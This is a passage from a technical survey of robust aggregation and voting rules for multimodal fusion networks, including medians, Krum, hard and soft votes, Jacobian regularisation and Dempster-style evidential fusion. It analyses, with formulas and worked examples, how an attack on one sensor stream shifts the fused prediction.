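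Scale matters too. If the camera's values lie near ±100 and the others near ±1, the camera is always at one extreme, so the median almost never selects it. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle in cars that exchange features over radio. The cars' encoders differ in what each channel means, spatial resolution and scale, so fusing their features fails unless a trained module translates them first.

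Contrastive training is one way to create a shared space. It takes a batch of $B$ clips and scales every embedding to length 1. For the picture $u_i$ and sound $v_i$ of clip $i$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle u_i, v_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(\langle u_i, v_j\rangle/\tau)}.$$

The inner product $\langle u_i, v_j\rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near misses. The loss is small when a picture is closer to its own sound than to the sounds of other clips. Since the inner product multiplies each coordinate of one embedding by the same coordinate of the other, shuffling the coordinates of only one encoder would now ruin the match. *Query-Conditioned Spherical Centroid Aggregation for Multimodal Retrieval* (Mehrish, Nag and Vascon, 2026) uses a loss of this form with a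 model that places video, sound, subtitles and text on one sphere.

A separate alignment module can do the same job. In *Cocoon* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a small network added to a camera-lidar detector projects both sensors' features for each possible object into a common space.

Contrastive training makes matching embeddings comparable but not necessarily close. Mehrish and colleagues, for example, use a batch size of 128 and a temperature of 0.07. With these values, if a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its own sound and 0.2 with each of the 127 other sounds, the fraction inside the logarithm is already about 0.98, so the loss can fall only slightly further. Yet two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are still 0.63 apart.

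### Guarantees for one bad stream in three

Allouah and colleagues measure the quality of a rule $F$ by a constant $\kappa$. For every set $S$ of $n-f$ inputs that might be the clean ones, with mean $\bar z_S$, the rule must satisfy

$$\|F(z_1,\dots,z_n) - \bar z_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \|z_i - \bar z_S\|^2.$$

The squared error is thus at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the clean inputs, whatever values the bad inputs take. The proven constants depend on $r = f/(n-2f)$, which equals 1 when one of three streams is bad. With only three streams, simple geometry also gives the exact worst case.

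| Rule | Proven $\kappa$ | Value for one bad in three | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $6r(1+r)$ | 12 | 1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 16 | 1 |
| Geometric median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 16 | 1 |
| Krum, adapted version | $6(1+r)$ | 12 | 9 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $r$ | 1 | – |

The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median are the same rule here, so the difference between the constants 12 and 16 comes only from the methods of proof. The exact value follows because the median of the three numbers always lies between the two clean ones. In each coordinate, the median is therefore at most half their difference from their mean, and the squares of these half-differences sum to exactly the clean variance. If the clean values are 0.9 and 1.1, a constant of 12 allows any output from 0.65 to 1.35, but the median always stays between 0.9 and 1.1.

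Krum's worst case is higher because an attacked embedding can still belong to the closest pair when it lies beyond one clean embedding, on the side away from the other.

No rule can have a constant $\kappa$ below 1. Suppose the three streams send 0, 0 and 1. If the two zeros are the clean values, their variance is zero and the rule must output 0. But if the clean values are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 0.25, so the same output has a squared error of 0.25 and $\kappa$ must be at least 1. In a multimodal network, a rule that uses only the values cannot distinguish an attacked stream from a clean one that has detected something the others missed.

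Other papers measure the error differently. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the largest deviation of any clean input from the clean mean. With two clean inputs, this measure is the same as the one above, and the paper's constant for the trimmed mean is 4 instead of 12. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) proves that the geometric median's error is at most $2(1+r)$ times the average clean deviation, which is again a factor of 4.

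Dong and colleagues also bound the length of the geometric median. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs is bad and no clean input is longer than $R$, then

$$\|\mathrm{GM}(z)\| \le \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}\, R,$$

which is $4R$ for $\alpha = 1/3$. For contrastive embeddings this bound is useless, because every embedding has length 1 and even their plain mean cannot be longer than 1.

Bounds this loose are informative only when the clean embeddings are close together. The table applies the trimmed-mean constant of 12 to two clean unit vectors.

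| Cosine between the clean embeddings | Distance of each from their mean | Error that $\kappa = 12$ allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 2.05 |

At a cosine of 0.8, the zero vector is 0.95 from the clean mean, so the bound allows the loss of all the information. At 0.3, the bound excludes no output, since no unit vector is more than 1.81 from the clean mean. The exact constant of 1 gives much smaller errors of 0.07, 0.32 and 0.59, but these also grow as the clean streams disagree more.

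Fixing the length of the embeddings removes much of the danger that the median guards against, because an attacker can no longer send an extreme value such as 100. If both clean streams send the same unit vector, an attack can turn the direction of the mean by at most 30 degrees and cannot move the median. If the clean embeddings are perpendicular, an attack can turn the mean by up to 45 degrees, and the median has no comparable advantage, as the next example shows.

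### What the attacker can still choose

The coordinate-wise median stays between the two clean values, but the attacker chooses where. If the clean embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an attacker who sends (100, 100) makes the median (1, 1), and one who sends (−100, −100) makes it (0, 0). The other two sign combinations produce the remaining corners of the unit square, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attacker can also produce any point inside the square by sending that point.

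Two of those corners resemble neither clean embedding. Suppose the final layer adds the two coordinates and reports a car if the sum is above 0.5. Each clean embedding sums to 1, so either stream alone would give the right answer. The median (0, 0) sums to 0, so the network misses the car.

In a realistic embedding, small disagreements accumulate in the same way as the small pixel changes of an ordinary attack. If the clean embeddings are $a$ and $b$ and the final layer has weights $w$, an attacker can lower the score below that of the clean mean by

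$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{j} |w_j|\,|a_j - b_j|.$$

With 512 coordinates, weights of ±0.05 and clean values that differ by 0.1 in each coordinate, the attacker can lower the score by 1.28 by moving the median only 0.05 in each coordinate. If both clean streams have a score of 1, the score drops to −0.28.

The geometric median limits the attacker more in this case. With two clean embeddings, the attacker can move it to exactly those points from which the segment between them spans an angle of at least 120 degrees. These points form a narrow spindle around the segment, and the same attack lowers the score by at most 0.74, so the score stays positive. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median also doesn't depend on the choice of axes. In the two-coordinate example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees shrinks the square that the coordinate-wise median can reach to the segment between the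 clean embeddings, where the sum is always 1. A contrastive loss depends only on inner products, which don't change when all embeddings rotate together, so it leaves the axes, and therefore how far an attacker can move the coordinate-wise median, largely to chance.

An attacker can move the geometric median in directions that neither clean stream uses, because the spindle extends into them. If the clean embeddings are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the attacker can raise the third coordinate of the output to 0.41, whereas the coordinate-wise median would keep it at 0.

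Xie and colleagues make the general objection that a bounded distance from the right value does not guarantee a useful result. In their example, the clean values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and the two bad values are −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is close to the clean mean but has the wrong sign. They were writing about training, where the sign determines whether a model improves, but a classifier near its decision boundary has the same problem.

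These calculations let the attacker choose any embedding. A real attacker has to produce it through small changes to the pixels, and some embeddings may be impossible to produce that way, so the actual damage could be smaller.

### Information that only one stream carries

A median can lose information even when no modality is under attack. In the traffic-light example, the camera might send 1 for "red" in some coordinate while lidar and radar send 0. The mean keeps a third of the camera's signal, but the median is 0 whether or not the light is red.

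Encoders trained together with the median could avoid this. If lidar always sent 0 in that coordinate and radar always sent 1, the median would equal the camera's value whenever that value lay between 0 and 1. But an attacker who controls the camera could then set the coordinate anywhere from 0 to 1. Any fusion layer that passes on information from the camera alone has the same weakness, because an attacker can use the same route.

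Distributed learning has a close parallel in workers whose data differ. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give three counterexamples to what they call middle-seeking rules, all without a single bad worker:

- An odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 at random. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always output +1 or −1, however many workers there are.
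- Half of the training examples belong to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Updates from the same class resemble each other, so the rules keep selecting updates for the two commonest classes and the model never learns the rest.
- The values follow a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5. Its median is about 1.26, and more data does not close the gap.

The second example is the most informative for a multimodal network. The rule discards a rare but correct signal because it looks like an outlier.

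In another paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured the loss in accuracy. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits, first with 20 clean workers and some digits more common than others, then with 25 workers, five of which copied a clean worker's updates. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, differing data | Copying attack, similar data | Copying attack, differing data |
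|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |

All the rules do about equally well when the workers' data are similar, but when the data differ, the plain mean beats every robust rule, even under attack. The figures don't transfer to multimodal fusion, because errors in training build up over many updates, while fusion happens once per input.

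The copying attack does transfer, and it is especially simple with three streams. If an attacker makes the camera's embedding equal to the lidar's, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all output the lidar embedding, whatever the third stream contains. Comparing the streams would not expose a false value, but the output loses all information that only the camera or the third stream carried. Dong and colleagues use the same construction with three participants to show that a single copier can hold the geometric median at one clean participant's value indefinitely.

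Both papers on differing data propose remedies, but these need many inputs. Bucketing averages the inputs in random groups before taking the median. With three streams, groups of two leave only two values, one of them contaminated. Nearest-neighbour mixing, the method of Allouah and colleagues, replaces each input with the average of its $n-f$ nearest inputs, counting itself. With clean values of 0 and 1 and an attacked value of 1.99, the plain median is 1. After mixing, the values are 0.5, 1.495 and 1.495, so the median rises to 1.495, further from the clean mean of 0.5.

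Centred clipping is a better fit in principle. It starts from a guess $v$, such as the previous output, and limits how far each input can pull the result away from it:

$$\mathrm{CC}(z) = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|z_i - v\|}\Big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest pull allowed. A stream that disagrees with the others keeps some influence, and with three streams, an attack on one can shift the result by at most $2\tau/3$ in a single step. In the digit experiments, clipping matched the mean when there was no attack and reached 91.5% on differing data under the copying attack. However, Dong and colleagues' guarantee for clipping covers at most one bad input in ten, and clipping depends on a good starting guess.

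### Tests on multimodal networks

There is very little direct evidence for these rules in multimodal fusion. A limited search found no experiment that combines modality embeddings with a median, trimmed mean, geometric median or Krum and then attacks one stream. Experiments of this kind may exist in neighbouring fields such as biometrics. Yang and colleagues' experiments would have suited such a test, but their baselines did not include a median-type rule.

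The detector of Cho and colleagues comes closest, though it uses the geometric median as a reference point and not as the fused output. During training, the network learns a set of points in the common space, each intended to be the geometric median of a group of similar features. For a new object, the detector measures how unusual each sensor's feature is by its distance to the nearest such point, then converts these distances into weights for camera and lidar. When the camera malfunctioned, this improved average precision by 15% over fixed fusion. The result supports measuring distances in an aligned space, but it doesn't test the median's resistance to a bad stream, because the detector has only two streams and was tested on natural and artificial corruptions, not optimised attacks.

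Some evidence suggests that treating all streams alike hurts performance on clean data. Mehrish and colleagues compared three earlier methods for combining video, sound and subtitles in a search task. In 12 of 14 comparisons, the combination found the right clip less often than the best single stream did. In their own method, giving the streams equal weights instead of weights that depend on the search query lowered performance by 4.0 to 11.2 percentage points on four datasets. None of these methods is a median, but a median also cannot favour the stream that is most informative for a given input.

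Outside multimodal fusion, these rules have worked well when the inputs share a space from the start. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) studies robots that predict several actions ahead, so each moment has several overlapping predictions. Replacing their average with a coordinate-wise median still protected the robots when the attacker's optimisation effort increased tenfold, while a competing defence lost most of its effect. An attack that shifted all the predictions equally remained undetectable. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies the geometric median to scores from a panel of language models acting as judges. In its illustrations with 30% corrupted judges, the mean moves more than halfway towards the corrupted scores, while the geometric median stays among the uncorrupted ones. In both cases, the clean inputs are estimates of the same thing, which is much less true of a picture and a soundtrack.

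A fair test on modality embeddings would also need a carefully designed attack. The gradient through the median is zero in any coordinate where the attacked stream has the highest or lowest value, because a small change to that value leaves the median unchanged. On a clean input with three comparable streams, this happens in about two thirds of the coordinates. PGD could stall as a result, as it can when a fusion layer picks a single expert. An attacker can again use a smooth approximation for the gradient, or first steer the embedding towards a chosen target, such as a copy of one clean stream.

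## Voting over the predictions of separate modalities

Taking a median of embeddings requires all the encoders to share an embedding space, which most multimodal networks lack. Voting over predictions avoids this problem. If every stream has its own classifier, they can all predict from the same set of labels, such as "car" and "no car", and the fusion layer can count the predictions for each label.

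### Hard, weighted and soft votes

In a hard vote, each classifier names one label and the label with the most votes wins. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, write this for $K$ streams with predicted labels $y_1, \dots, y_K$ as

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{y_k = y\}.$$

*MVRS* (2025) describes an emotion recogniser that combines predictions by voting. If body motion suggests joy, muscle activity and skin response together suggest joy, and eye tracking suggests sadness, the output is joy. An attacker who controls one stream can change only one vote, however much they alter that stream.

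A weighted vote counts some streams more than others. Morvant, Habrard and Ayache (2014), in *Majority Vote of Diverse Classifiers for Late Fusion*, learn fixed weights that favour classifiers whose predictions are uncorrelated. On clean photographs, with nine kinds of visual feature as the voters, this gave a mean average precision of 0.243, compared with 0.151 for a plain sum.

With three streams and two classes, a weighted hard vote gives the same result as an unweighted one if the largest weight is smaller than the other two combined, because any two streams still outvote the third. If the largest weight exceeds the other two combined, that stream decides alone, and an attacker needs to compromise only that one. Weights can also depend on each classifier's confidence on the current input, but a failing classifier often still has high confidence. In *Prediction certification cannot replace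 explanation certification* (2026), a system for Reddit data had an error rate of 45.0% when its text stream failed, with or without confidence weights.

A soft vote averages scores instead of counting labels. Yang and colleagues' mean fusion, which collapsed under single-source attacks, is a soft vote over logits, and logits have no upper limit. The next table uses the earlier example in which an attacker pushes one stream's score for "car" to −8.

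| Rule | Clean scores 1 and 1 | Clean scores 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of scores | −2, car missed | −1.33, car missed |
| Scores clipped to ±5, then averaged | −1, car missed | −0.33, car missed |
| Scores clipped to ±1, then averaged | 0.33, car found | 0.33, car found |
| Average of probabilities | 0.49, car missed | 0.59, car found |
| Hard vote | 2 to 1, car found | 2 to 1, car found |

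Clipping limits the attacked stream's influence, but it only helps if the cap is lower than the combined scores of the clean streams. A tight cap also discards most of the confidence information in the scores, and in the limit clipping becomes a hard vote.

An attacker who fully controls one stream can lower its probability for the correct class no further than 0. With one of three streams at 0, the average stays above one half only if the two clean probabilities add up to more than 1.5. Both must then be above 0.5, so a hard vote would also be right. With two classes and three streams, averaging probabilities therefore never beats a hard vote against such an attacker.

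Soft votes are usually better on clean data, because they let a confident classifier outweigh two doubtful ones. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) found that replacing an average with a hard vote lowered accuracy by 3% with three voters and 2% with seven. The same study found hard voting slightly less robust, but *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) found it more robust than summing logits. In both studies, all the voters read the same kind of input and an attack reaches all of them, so neither tests the case where one voter is bad and the rest are clean.

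### What a hard vote costs when the streams are weak

Yang and colleagues did not test a hard vote, but their results for single streams indicate a limit on what it could achieve. On the film reviews, which have two classes, they report 75.23% accuracy for text alone, 69.09% for video and 59.32% for sound. If an attacker always casts the text classifier's vote for the wrong answer, the result is right only when video and sound are both right.

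How often that happens depends on how their errors overlap. The rate is at most 59.3%, the accuracy of sound, and at least 69.09 + 59.32 − 100 = 28.4%. If the errors are independent, it is 0.6909 × 0.5932, or 41.0%. The same calculation works for the other two attacks.

| Stream under attack | Hard vote, lowest | Hard vote, independent errors | Hard vote, highest | Odd-one-out layer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
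| Text | 28.4% | 41.0% | 59.3% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Video | 34.6% | 44.6% | 59.3% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| Sound | 44.3% | 52.0% | 69.1% | 73.2% | 78.6% |

The vote scores below the odd-one-out layer in every row, even with the most favourable overlap. When video and sound disagree, the attacker can decide the result. The oracle avoids this because it can learn to rely on video over sound.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vote, because the last two columns are measurements and the attacker in the text experiment could replace only one word per sentence. Some text votes would still be correct after such an attack. If errors are independent, the text classifier would have to be right in about 54% of the cases where video and sound disagree for the vote to match the layer's 66.1%. This seems unlikely, because an ordinary fusion network got only 39.5% right under the same attack.

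Wahida and colleagues note that majority voting assumes independent or uncorrelated errors. Independence helps on clean data because two correct classifiers can outvote a wrong one, but it hurts when an attacker controls one of the three votes, because the other two classifiers must then both be right. With independent errors, the three film-review classifiers would get about 75.9% right on clean data and 41.0% with the text under attack. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, they would get only 69.1% on clean data but 59.3% under attack.

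This disadvantage is much smaller when each stream is nearly sufficient on its own. If two clean classifiers are each right 95% of the time, both are right at least 90% of the time, and the majority vote is then right whatever the third one predicts. The driving streams are closer to this case than the film reviews are.

### Ties and boxes

With more than two classes, three streams can predict three different labels, leaving no majority. On the kitchen videos, which have 126 verbs, the single-stream classifiers get 39.6% (picture), 53.2% (motion) and 40.7% (sound) of verbs right. If their errors were independent, at least two would be right in about 42% of clean clips, and exactly one in another 42%. Many of the clips with only one correct prediction would end in a three-way tie. Breaking ties in favour of motion, the most accurate stream, would classify some of them correctly, but it would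 also let an attacker who controls motion decide every tie. An attacker who can force a specific label doesn't need a tie, since matching a clean stream's mistake gives the wrong label two of the three votes.

With two streams, every disagreement is a tie. The closest recent test of this case is *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which combined a colour detector and an infrared detector for vehicles seen from a drone. For each object, with a set probability, the researchers replaced one detector's label with a random wrong one. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported objects that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found).

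| Rule | No attack | 90% of objects attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, ties go to the more confident detector | 0.672 | 0.376 |
| Vote, no answer on a tie | 0.672 | 0.16 |
| Better single detector | 0.680 | 0.367 |
| Consistency search | 0.672 | 0.395–0.410 |

The consistency search is Leiva and colleagues' own method. A classifier trained on clean data uses the distance between each detection's embedding and typical embeddings of every class to estimate whether the detection is an error. The method then accepts as many predictions as it can while keeping the number of conflicts within a set limit. In effect, it breaks ties with evidence from inside each stream, and it gains only 2 to 3 points over the confidence rule. The test may also overstate how well it works, because the researchers changed labels directly. This presumably left the embeddings as they were, so a flipped label would not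 match its own embedding, whereas an attack through the pixels would change both.

Voting on boxes also requires working out which boxes from different detectors show the same object. Leiva and colleagues assign a detected box to an object if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A car on the road has no list of correct boxes, so it would have to compare the detectors' boxes with each other. Two boxes of equal size fail the same test if one is shifted sideways by just over a third of its width, and an attacker could use such a shift to make one object count as two.

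A designer also has to decide how to count a missing box. If only the detectors that drew a box vote, one stream can add a false object by itself. If a missing box counts as a vote against an object and an object needs a majority, either of two streams can remove any object. On the drone images without an attack, the first rule gave a precision of 0.785 and a recall of 0.588, while requiring both detectors gave 0.962 and 0.484. With three streams and a majority requirement, one attacked stream can neither add an object that both others miss nor remove one that both others detect.

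### Averaging over many similar inputs

A plain average of predictions can withstand an attack on one input when the others are similar enough. Yang and colleagues showed this on UCF-101, a collection of videos of human actions, with a late-fusion network that averages its outputs for separate frames. They treated two to five frames of a clip as separate inputs and attacked one of them.

| Frames | Late fusion, clean | Late fusion, one frame attacked | Early fusion, clean | Early fusion, one frame attacked |
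|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.4% | 46.9% | 69.7% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 73.0% | 62.0% | 70.2% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 67.0% | 70.9% | 22.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that early fusion does worse because the attacked frame influences how the network extracts features from the clean ones.

A bound from Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, helps to explain the trend in the late-fusion results. Let $\xi_m$ be the margin by which stream $m$ prefers the right label to its closest competitor, $w_m$ its weight in the average, and $\tau_m$ the most that its margin can change per unit of change in its input. Gong and colleagues consider changes to both of two streams. If only stream 1 changes, the same reasoning shows that no change smaller than

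$$R = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, \xi_m}{w_1 \tau_1}$$

can alter the result. With equal weights, the weights cancel and $R$ is the sum of all the margins divided by $\tau_1$. Every clean frame that recognises the action adds its own margin, so the attacker has to make a larger change.

This also suggests why averaging the predictions of three unlike modalities gave such poor protection. Frames from one clip show nearly the same thing and produce scores on a similar scale. In the film reviews, sound alone gives the right answer only 59% of the time, so it often adds a small or negative margin. Separately trained classifiers may also produce scores on different scales, which lets one modality outweigh the rest.

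But redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, because the three driving streams are also highly redundant and mean fusion still collapsed on them, while accuracy on three video frames was still 62.0%. Yang and colleagues do not state how large a change they allowed on UCF-101, so that attack may have been weaker.

*MMCert* creates many redundant votes from a single multimodal input by running the network on random samples of each stream's elements, such as pixels or audio frames. It then takes a majority vote. If an attacker changes 1% of the pixels and each sample contains 20 pixels, about 82% of the samples contain no changed pixel. The majority vote is therefore provably robust when the number of changed elements is small, even if the attacker changes some in every stream. A PGD attack that slightly alters every pixel falls outside this guarantee because it affects every sample.

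### Limiting sensitivity instead of finding the culprit

The bound leaves a second route to robustness, which is to make the output less sensitive to the attacked stream. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization*, do this without comparing the streams to find an odd one out. They start from two separately trained classifiers with logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, and add the logits after a correction for how common each class is:

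$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z_A + z_B - \ln \mathrm{freq}).$$

They then insert a matrix $W_a$ in front of $z_A$ and compute it afresh for every input by minimising

$$(1-\gamma)\,\|J\, W_a W_A\|_F^2 + \gamma\,\|W_a - I\|_F^2.$$

$J$ describes how the output probabilities respond to small changes in the logits (up to sign), and $W_A$ contains the weights of classifier A's last layer. The first term is therefore the sensitivity of the output to A's features. The second term keeps $W_a$ close to the identity matrix $I$, which would leave the logits unchanged, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The method runs the network once to get $p$ and $J$, solves a linear matrix equation for $W_a$, and recomputes the output. Only the two classifiers need training.

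With two equally common classes, $\gamma = 0.1$ and the simplifying assumption that $W_A W_A^\top = I$, the matrix only shrinks the gap between A's scores for the two classes. Suppose an attack makes A's score for the wrong class 3 higher than its score for the right one, while clean stream B's score is 2 higher for the right class. The plain sum then favors the wrong class by 1. The matrix multiplies A's gap by about 0.42, which reduces it to 1.25, so the right class wins by 0.75. But if the attack raises A's gap to 8, the fused output is already almost certain and small changes hardly affect it, so the method has almost no sensitivity to reduce. It multiplies A's gap by 0.9998, and the wrong class still wins.

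Gao and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the output can move when the input changes by $\epsilon$. The limit is $l\sqrt{\gamma K/(2(1-\gamma))}\,\|\epsilon\|$, where $K$ is the number of classes and the encoder stretches changes by at most a factor $l$. The derivation uses a first-order approximation and holds $W_a$ fixed, although the method recomputes $W_a$ for the attacked input. The limit therefore does not guarantee robustness to large changes, as the example with a preference of 8 illustrates.

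The test datasets were spoken and written digits (AV-MNIST), emotions in filmed speech (RAVDESS) and everyday sounds with video (VGGSound). The table gives accuracy under PGD attack for classifiers with ordinary training. The last column gives the accuracy of the unattacked stream alone.

| Stream under attack | Plain fusion | With the matrix | Clean stream alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST, sound | 92.7% | 94.1% | 73.4% |
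| AV-MNIST, image | 79.9% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| RAVDESS, sound | 63.3% | 68.1% | 82.5% |
| RAVDESS, image | 21.8% | 23.5% | 71.9% |
| VGGSound, video | 26.0% | 28.5% | 54.4% |

The matrix helps in every row, but fusion beats the clean stream only in the first. The attack in that row was weak, since the sound classifier alone still got 77.8% right under it. Adversarial training of the attacked stream's classifier helped far more than the matrix did. With the RAVDESS image under attack, it raised plain fusion's accuracy from 21.8% to 74.2%, and the matrix then added 0.9 points. On clean data, the matrix sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, lowering accuracy by 2.3 points on AV-MNIST when applied to the image.

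In these tests, Gao and colleagues applied the matrix only to the stream they had attacked, so the method did not have to identify the corrupted stream. A further VGGSound experiment is meant to test the method when the corrupted stream is unknown. However, its results for the ordinarily trained pair are identical to those with a known corrupted stream, so the matrix may still have acted on the attacked stream alone. For one adversarially trained pair in that experiment, the matrix lowered accuracy under attack from 56.4% to 44.7%. Gao and colleagues describe no attack designed to get around the matrix, although the two-class example suggests an obvious one, which is to push the fused output quickly to a confident wrong answer.

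## Weighting streams by conflict and credibility

A hard vote gives every stream equal influence, however uncertain its prediction. In evidential fusion, each stream also outputs an estimate of how much evidence it has. For example, a lidar classifier can output zero evidence about the colour of a traffic light, and the fusion layer then relies on the camera. But an attacker who causes a stream to make a wrong prediction may also be able to raise that stream's estimated certainty.

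### Belief, uncertainty and Dempster's rule

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, give each stream (a "view" in their field) its own classifier. Its last layer outputs a non-negative number $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, called the evidence for that class. From these numbers follow a belief $b_k$ in each class and an overall uncertainty $u$:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = K + \sum_{k} e_k.$$

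The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. With two classes, evidence of 3 for "car" and 0 for "no car" gives $S = 5$, a belief of 0.6 in "car" and an uncertainty of 0.4. A stream with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1. Training rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others.

Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, combines two streams as follows:

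$$b_k = \frac{u^2 b_k^1 + u^1 b_k^2 + b_k^1 b_k^2}{1-C}, \qquad u = \frac{u^1 u^2}{1-C}, \qquad C = \sum_{i \ne j} b_i^1 b_j^2.$$

The superscripts number the streams. $C$ is their conflict, the share of belief that falls on incompatible pairs of classes. The rule discards that share and rescales the rest to add up to one. For three streams, it combines two and then combines the result with the third.

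Suppose two honest streams each hold a belief of 0.6 in the right class and an uncertainty of 0.4. They don't conflict, so together they have a belief of 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.84 and an uncertainty of 0.16. The attacked stream holds a belief of 0.99 in a wrong class and an uncertainty of 0.01. Now $C = 0.84 \times 0.99 \approx 0.832$, and the rule divides by $1 - C \approx 0.168$:

$$b_{\text{wrong}} \approx \frac{0.99 \times 0.16}{0.168} \approx 0.94, \qquad b_{\text{right}} \approx \frac{0.84 \times 0.01}{0.168} \approx 0.05, \qquad u \approx \frac{0.16 \times 0.01}{0.168} \approx 0.01.$$

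The network gives the wrong answer with near certainty, although two of its three streams support the right one and a hard vote would have chosen it. Han and colleagues intended the prediction to depend on a single stream when only that stream has low uncertainty. This is sensible if the other streams are merely blurred, but it lets one confident stream override a majority.

When each stream puts all its belief in one class, the attacker wins if the attacked stream's uncertainty is smaller than the product of the honest streams' uncertainties. Here the product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the attacker would have won with any belief above 0.84 in the attacked stream. It would take six honest streams, each with an uncertainty of 0.4, to outweigh an attacked stream with an uncertainty of 0.01.

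Rewriting the rule in terms of evidence shows why the conflict offers no protection. Since $e_k = K b_k / u$, the factor $1 - C$ cancels, leaving

$$e_k = e_k^1 + e_k^2 + \frac{e_k^1 e_k^2}{K}.$$

The last term adds evidence when streams agree, but no term penalizes conflict. With two classes, the unattacked streams give the right class a combined evidence of 3 + 3 + 9/2 = 10.5, against 198 from the attacked stream. Evidence has no upper limit, so one stream can outweigh any fixed number of others, as it can under a plain mean.

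The bonus also assumes that the streams are independent. If two streams repeat the same information, the rule counts it twice. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026) addresses this problem.

### Averaging the evidence

Xu, Si and colleagues (2024) object in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* that under Dempster's rule, adding a stream always lowers the uncertainty, even when it contradicts the rest. In their example, two people look at a red ball. One calls it red and the other, who is colour-blind, calls it green. Someone who doesn't know which of them is colour-blind should not become more certain after hearing both.

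Their method, ECML, measures the conflict degree between two streams $A$ and $B$ as

$$c(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |p_k^A - p_k^B| \,\cdot\, (1-u^A)(1-u^B), \qquad p_k = b_k + \frac{u}{K}.$$

The first factor is the distance between the two sets of class probabilities, and the second is small if either stream is uncertain. The conflict degree is 1 only when two fully certain streams support different classes. In the two-class example, the attacked stream has a conflict degree of about 0.47 with each honest stream, and the honest streams have a conflict degree of 0 with each other.

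These three numbers clearly identify the attacked stream, but ECML does not use them during fusion. Training adds the conflict degree to the loss so that the classifiers learn to agree on clean data, while fusion only averages the evidence. In the example, the averages are 2 for the right class and 66 for the wrong one, which gives a belief of 0.94 in the wrong class and an uncertainty of 0.03, nearly the same as with Dempster's rule. The ratio of wrong to right evidence is even worse, at 33 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, because averaging gives no extra weight to agreement between streams.

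Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues identify two faults in this rule in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024). The fused uncertainty is the harmonic mean of the streams' uncertainties, so it stays low when two confident streams contradict each other. The result also depends on the order of the streams if the rule averages them pair by pair. Evidence of 3, 5 and 10 gives 7 in that order and 5.25 in reverse, because the last stream always gets half the weight. Averaging all the streams at once removes the dependence on order but not the first fault.

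Xu and colleagues tested ECML on six datasets. In most of these, the "views" are different sets of features computed from the same image. To create conflict, they added random noise to some test examples and replaced one stream in others with data from a different class.

| Dataset | Dempster's rule, normal | Dempster's rule, with conflict | ECML, normal | ECML, with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
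| PIE (faces) | 91.9% | 61.7% | 94.7% | 84.0% |
| Scene15 (places) | 67.7% | 42.3% | 76.2% | 57.0% |
| HandWritten (digits) | 98.5% | 92.8% | 99.4% | 94.4% |

ECML is clearly better here, though the results do not separate the effect of averaging from that of training the streams to agree. Its uncertainty also rose with the noise level. These tests include no optimised attack, which matters for a method that relies on uncertainty estimates. Noise usually leaves a classifier with little evidence for any class, and a stream swapped for one from another class is about as confident as a clean stream. An attacker, however, can search for an input that produces more evidence for a wrong class than clean data normally produce for the right one.

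### Discounting and filtering

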